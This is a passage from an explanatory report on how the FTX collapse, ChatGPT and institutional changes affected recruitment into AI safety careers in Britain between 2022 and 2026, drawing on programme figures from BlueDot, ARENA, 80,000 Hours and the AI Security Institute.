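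BlueDot Impact, another EV project, kept teaching. Its first alignment course after the collapse had an application deadline of 5 January 2023 and ran from February to April, according to BlueDot's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*. BlueDot then did no marketing and relied entirely on word of mouth, so it was vulnerable if members of the movement had stopped recommending its courses. But by the time it published its plans for 2024, more than 2,000 people had graduated from its AI safety courses, and by 2026 it had trained more than 5,000 people worldwide. Part of the growth came from better software, which by the end of 2023 let the team start a course every month instead of every four or five months.

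BlueDot also traced the 342 people it had offered places on its 2022 alignment course. Eighteen were already working on AI safety when they applied, and 123 were doing so by early 2024, nearly all of them full-time. So 105 people entered the field during a period that included FTX's failure and the worst of the funding shortage. BlueDot thought that about 20 of them would not have entered without the course, and that the other 85 were already heading into the field.

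These figures are good evidence that the crisis did not stop people who were already entering the field. They are weaker evidence about Britain, because BlueDot did not publish how many of the 342 lived there. They also don't show whether 105 was a normal number, which might have been 130 in a calmer year.

### Training places in Britain

Technical training in London is the best-documented British route into AI safety careers. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches people who can already program the machine learning that safety research requires. Its second round opened in May 2023, six months after FTX collapsed, in rented offices at Moorgate that it shared with SERI MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors. Open Philanthropy had funded ARENA that February, three months after pausing most of its new commitments on AI risk, and later gave it another £100,000.

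The table gives ARENA's own figures for the rounds since then. The last column shows how many people had a full-time job or a firm offer in AI safety when the course ended.

| Round | Applications | Took part | Job or offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2024 | Not given | 11 | Not given |
| September–October 2024 | About 350 | 33 | 4 |
| April–May 2025 | About 350 | 28 | 8 |
| September–October 2025 | About 280 | 27 | 4 |
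| January–February 2026 | About 370 | 29 | Not given |
| May–June 2026 | 571 | 26 | 6 |

That makes 154 places in two and a half years. The rise from 11 places to 33 during 2024 looks like a recovery from a year of scarce funding, but ARENA also had a new team and more office space by that autumn, so money may not have been what limited it earlier. There are no figures from before the crisis for comparison.

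The job column also does not show how many people got jobs because of the course. ARENA says that most of the eight people with offers in spring 2025, and all six in summer 2026, already had them when the course began. They wanted the training for jobs they were going to do anyway. The column leaves out any offers made after the last day of the course, when many of the others were still applying.

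The number of training places in London also doesn't show how many people entered the field in Britain. In autumn 2025 ARENA drew people from Britain, Kenya, Argentina, South Korea and the Philippines, but it doesn't publish the number from each country. Some of those from abroad will have gone home to work, while others probably stayed.

Adding up participants across programmes makes the count less reliable, because some people attend several. *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, a list from the Cambridge research programme ERA, includes one fellow who had already completed ARENA and two other courses and had taught for BlueDot. Applicants overlap even more. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes one person's applications to several programmes in a single season, including 22 hours spent on the MATS application. If 571 people apply to ARENA and 500 to another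 fellowship, the number of individual applicants could be anywhere from 571 to 1,071.

Other British programmes publish less. LASR Labs, a 13-week research programme in London, says 90% of its past participants have gone on to work in AI safety or security, some at the British government's AI Security Institute. It does not say how many people that is, and it seeks applicants who hope to join a technical safety team within a year, so a high rate is unsurprising. GovAI still runs summer and winter fellowships in Britain. According to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, it has added a track for people who do not want to do research, but it gives no applicant numbers there.

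Based on these records, a lasting fall in the number of training places looks unlikely. A shortage in 2023 remains possible, because that year has the fewest British figures.

### ChatGPT, Bletchley and a new employer

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The release gave people a reason to take AI seriously just after FTX's collapse had given them one to avoid effective altruists. Comparing applications to BlueDot before and after November 2022 therefore measures the combined effect of both events, and a large rise caused by ChatGPT could easily hide a fall caused by FTX.

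The government's interest followed the same progress in AI. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalled that the pace of development had surprised "even" them, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak launched a taskforce that June. It had 14 researchers, according to an early ministerial answer (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*). At the Bletchley Park summit in November, he announced that the taskforce would become a permanent institute.

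The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, had roughly 100 employees by May 2026, according to The New York Times. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, so the newspaper may have counted only technical staff. Pay below the most senior posts goes up to £145,000. The institute was still recruiting in September 2026, when applications closed for a post on its Misuse Red Team, which tries to break the safeguards on AI models.

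The AI Security Institute's hundred jobs are a lot in a field where ARENA trains fewer than 30 people at a time, but they did not all go to new entrants. Several of the institute's leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so hiring them did not add to the field. Others came from the intelligence services and may never have heard of effective altruism. In 2025 the government gave the institute a stronger national security remit, and that July the institute began a search for specialists in cybercrime, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). Experienced cybercrime specialists are useful recruits, but hiring them doesn't show whether student groups and conferences still bring people into AI safety.

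In 2021, a graduate who wanted to work on AI safety in Britain without joining an AI company had few choices besides a doctorate, a small charity or a grant. From 2023, they could also apply for a salaried government job at the institute. These jobs probably made up for some of the posts that donors stopped funding, although a beginner with six months' savings and no publications could not easily get one.

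### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford's best-known centre for AI safety research, closed on 16 April 2024. It had helped to create the study of existential risk. The dates do not support a connection between its closure and FTX's bankruptcy seventeen months earlier.

The institute had around 40 staff just before the pandemic, according to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, stopped it from hiring and raising money. GovAI, which had become the institute's largest team, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. By June 2022, when FTX was still giving money away, the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

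Open Philanthropy had awarded the institute £13.3 million in 2018, so lack of money did not cause its problems either. Much of the award went unspent because the institute could not hire people with it.

Nick Bostrom, director of the Future of Humanity Institute, told Ough that the university's stated reason for the closure was that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. The university's public statement says only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. The institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Some former staff thought the institute was partly to blame. One said it had suffered badly for being uncooperative, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom for neglecting the relationship with the university.

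In a separate scandal in January 2023, Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. By Bostrom's account, it also told him that the email had played no part in the closure.

The FTX collapse may have made the institute harder to save. Staff had travelled to and from the Bahamas, where FTX was based, in the summer of 2022, and Ough thinks the fraud damaged the reputations of both the institute and the movement. The institute's senior staff discussed moving to the physics department or leaving the university, and a better reputation might have helped them. But this is a guess, and by its last year the institute had already been shrinking for three years.

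The 2020 freeze was the important event for careers because it stopped the supply of new posts at the institute, which had offered two-year posts to promising young researchers since 2018, as well as doctoral scholarships. Sandberg writes that the institute lost most of its junior researchers as a result. The freeze, rather than the FTX collapse, was also why a student might have found no such post in 2023, although it would have been reasonable to blame FTX.

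### Three comparisons

Comparing Britain with the United States is one way to separate the effects of the FTX collapse from those of Wytham Abbey and the Charity Commission inquiry. The collapse affected both countries, whereas the inquiry concerned a British charity and Wytham Abbey is a British house. If recruitment had grown more slowly in Britain than in the United States, the British scandals might be the reason.

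Nobody seems to have published matching counts for Britain and America. Even if someone had, a gap in either direction could come from differences between the two countries' employers. America has most of the leading AI companies, but its counterpart to the AI Security Institute will receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. GovAI says it has expanded in both countries and now offers a fellowship in Washington as well as its British ones.

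Use of the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024. Over the same two years, 80,000 Hours and BlueDot, which don't have "effective altruism" in their names, both grew. Applications to 80,000 Hours rose by 40% and then by 19%. One would expect this pattern if people still wanted to work on AI but had lost enthusiasm for effective altruism.

A third comparison is between projects that had counted on FTX's money and those that had not. FTX promised CEA far more than any other British project that brings people into the field, while 80,000 Hours and BlueDot are not on the lists of FTX's British grants. CEA's decline could therefore come from its awkward name or from the lost money, and three organisations are too few to separate the two effects. 80,000 Hours was also buying advertisements, and both it and BlueDot had more to gain than CEA from public excitement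 about AI.

### Estimating the loss of applicants

Figures from 80,000 Hours allow a rough estimate of the worldwide loss, but it depends on how many people we assume would have applied for advice without the scandals. The table gives estimates under four such assumptions. The actual numbers of applicants were 7,949 in 2023 and 9,444 in 2024.

| Assumed growth after 2022 | Expected 2023 | Actual against expected | Expected 2024 | Actual against expected |
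|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,663 | +40% | 5,663 | +67% |
| 2,377 more each year, the average for 2020–22 | 8,040 | −1% | 10,417 | −9% |
| 3,470 more each year, as in 2022 | 9,133 | −13% | 12,603 | −25% |
| Two and a half times as many each year, as in 2020–22 | 14,158 | −44% | 35,394 | −73% |

The last row is plausible only for a short time, since few services keep growing at that rate. The first row is too pessimistic. Between these two, the loss in 2023 might have been close to zero or about an eighth.

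Allowing for ChatGPT could overturn even that result. The fair comparison is with a 2023 that had ChatGPT and no scandal, but the table projects from years before ChatGPT existed. If ChatGPT brought in 2,000 extra applicants that year, which is a guess, the second row's expected figure rises from 8,040 to 10,040 and the loss from 1% to 21%. The data do not rule out an increase of 500, 2,000 or 4,000. The advertising also raises the expected figure if 80,000 Hours would have bought it without the scandal.

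Applications continued to grow, but more slowly. The application figures cannot establish how much of the slowdown FTX caused, and a service that had grown sixfold in two years was likely to grow more slowly at some point.

When a programme turns away more than nine applicants in ten, a drop in applications affects who gets in more than how many people do. If the scandals put off a quarter of the people who would otherwise have applied to ARENA in 2026, the programme would have received about 760 applications without them instead of 571, but it would still have had fewer than 30 places. The number of advice calls is similarly limited by the number of advisers.

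This is the best argument that Britain lost few AI safety workers because of damaged reputations, and it implies that the funding shortage mattered more, because money pays for places. The argument fails if the people who stayed away were the best ones, which is possible because able graduates have plenty of other offers and can avoid a field associated with fraud. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reports that employers said its job board was sending them more weak candidates in 2025 than in 2024, so a large number of applicants doesn't guarantee good ones. But a popular field attracts weak candidates whether or not the strong ones have left, and nobody has compared the strongest applicants of 2022 with those of 2023.

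### Changed routes

Individual careers suggest that people more often found other ways to work in AI safety than gave up. Benjamin Hilton wrote about technical careers in AI for 80,000 Hours and later appeared in an AI Security Institute advertisement as the manager hiring for a new team. Jade Leung belonged to the early governance group at the Future of Humanity Institute, led OpenAI's governance team and became the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer. The government hired both despite their past work at organisations close to effective altruism.

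Xander Davies, an American computer scientist who studied at Harvard, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. At 25 he was leading the team that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. He might well have come to Britain even without the FTX collapse, so his case is a reason not to treat Britain's gains as recoveries from it.

Most of the Future of Humanity Institute's senior researchers continued to work in or near AI safety after the institute closed. Toby Ord moved to AI governance work elsewhere in Oxford, and Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI. There are fewer accounts of people who left the field, and the clearest British case, that of Korbinian Kettnaker, who lost a place at Cambridge, was not in AI safety.

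In 2022 the usual route into AI safety ran through Oxford and Cambridge, student groups and small grants, but by 2026 much of it ran through London. BlueDot had moved there from Cambridge, and ARENA and LASR Labs worked from a shared office, the London Initiative for Safe AI. ARENA had been there since January 2024, alongside BlueDot and the research group Apollo, and counted 80 to 100 people in the office that autumn. Newcomers there can meet possible employers over lunch without joining a movement.

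FTX was only partly responsible for this, because 80,000 Hours and BlueDot had their own reasons to concentrate on AI. Since 2025, 80,000 Hours has also set a higher bar for advising people who are not mainly interested in AI, as the head of its advice team explained in *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising*.

The newcomers may be more experienced too. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA's course in June 2026, 12 had or were working towards a doctorate, and eight had done AI safety work before. Earlier rounds had more software engineers. A course for people with this much experience is not much use to a second-year undergraduate, who in 2022 might have had a travel grant and a reading group instead.

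### People who never applied

Suppose Hannah, the imaginary Oxford student, had been a year younger and arrived in October 2022. The friend who would have taken her to a talk reads about FTX in November and decides not to mention effective altruism for a while. Hannah finishes her degree, becomes an actuary and enjoys it. She can't be counted as someone who left AI safety because she never entered it. She also never applied for a course or turned down a grant, and she has no complaint to report in a survey.

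Recruitment figures all leave out people who were put off before they made contact. 80,000 Hours counts people once they ask for advice, ARENA once they apply, and the surveys of effective altruists once they have joined the movement. All of these figures could look healthy even if the scandals did most of their harm before that point. Records can also miss people who do enter the field. About half of those who eventually got the jobs for which 80,000 Hours ran searches had never been in its database.

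BlueDot received 450 applications for its 2022 course and offered 342 places. It also had the career plans of the other 108 applicants on file, and tracing them would show how many entered AI safety without the course. To study people who never applied to anything, a researcher would need a list made for another purpose, such as everyone who began a mathematics or computer science degree at a few universities in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The researcher could ask them what they had heard about AI safety, what they had thought of the people involved and what they did next, but this would be slow, and many would no longer remember. No such study of British students appears to exist.
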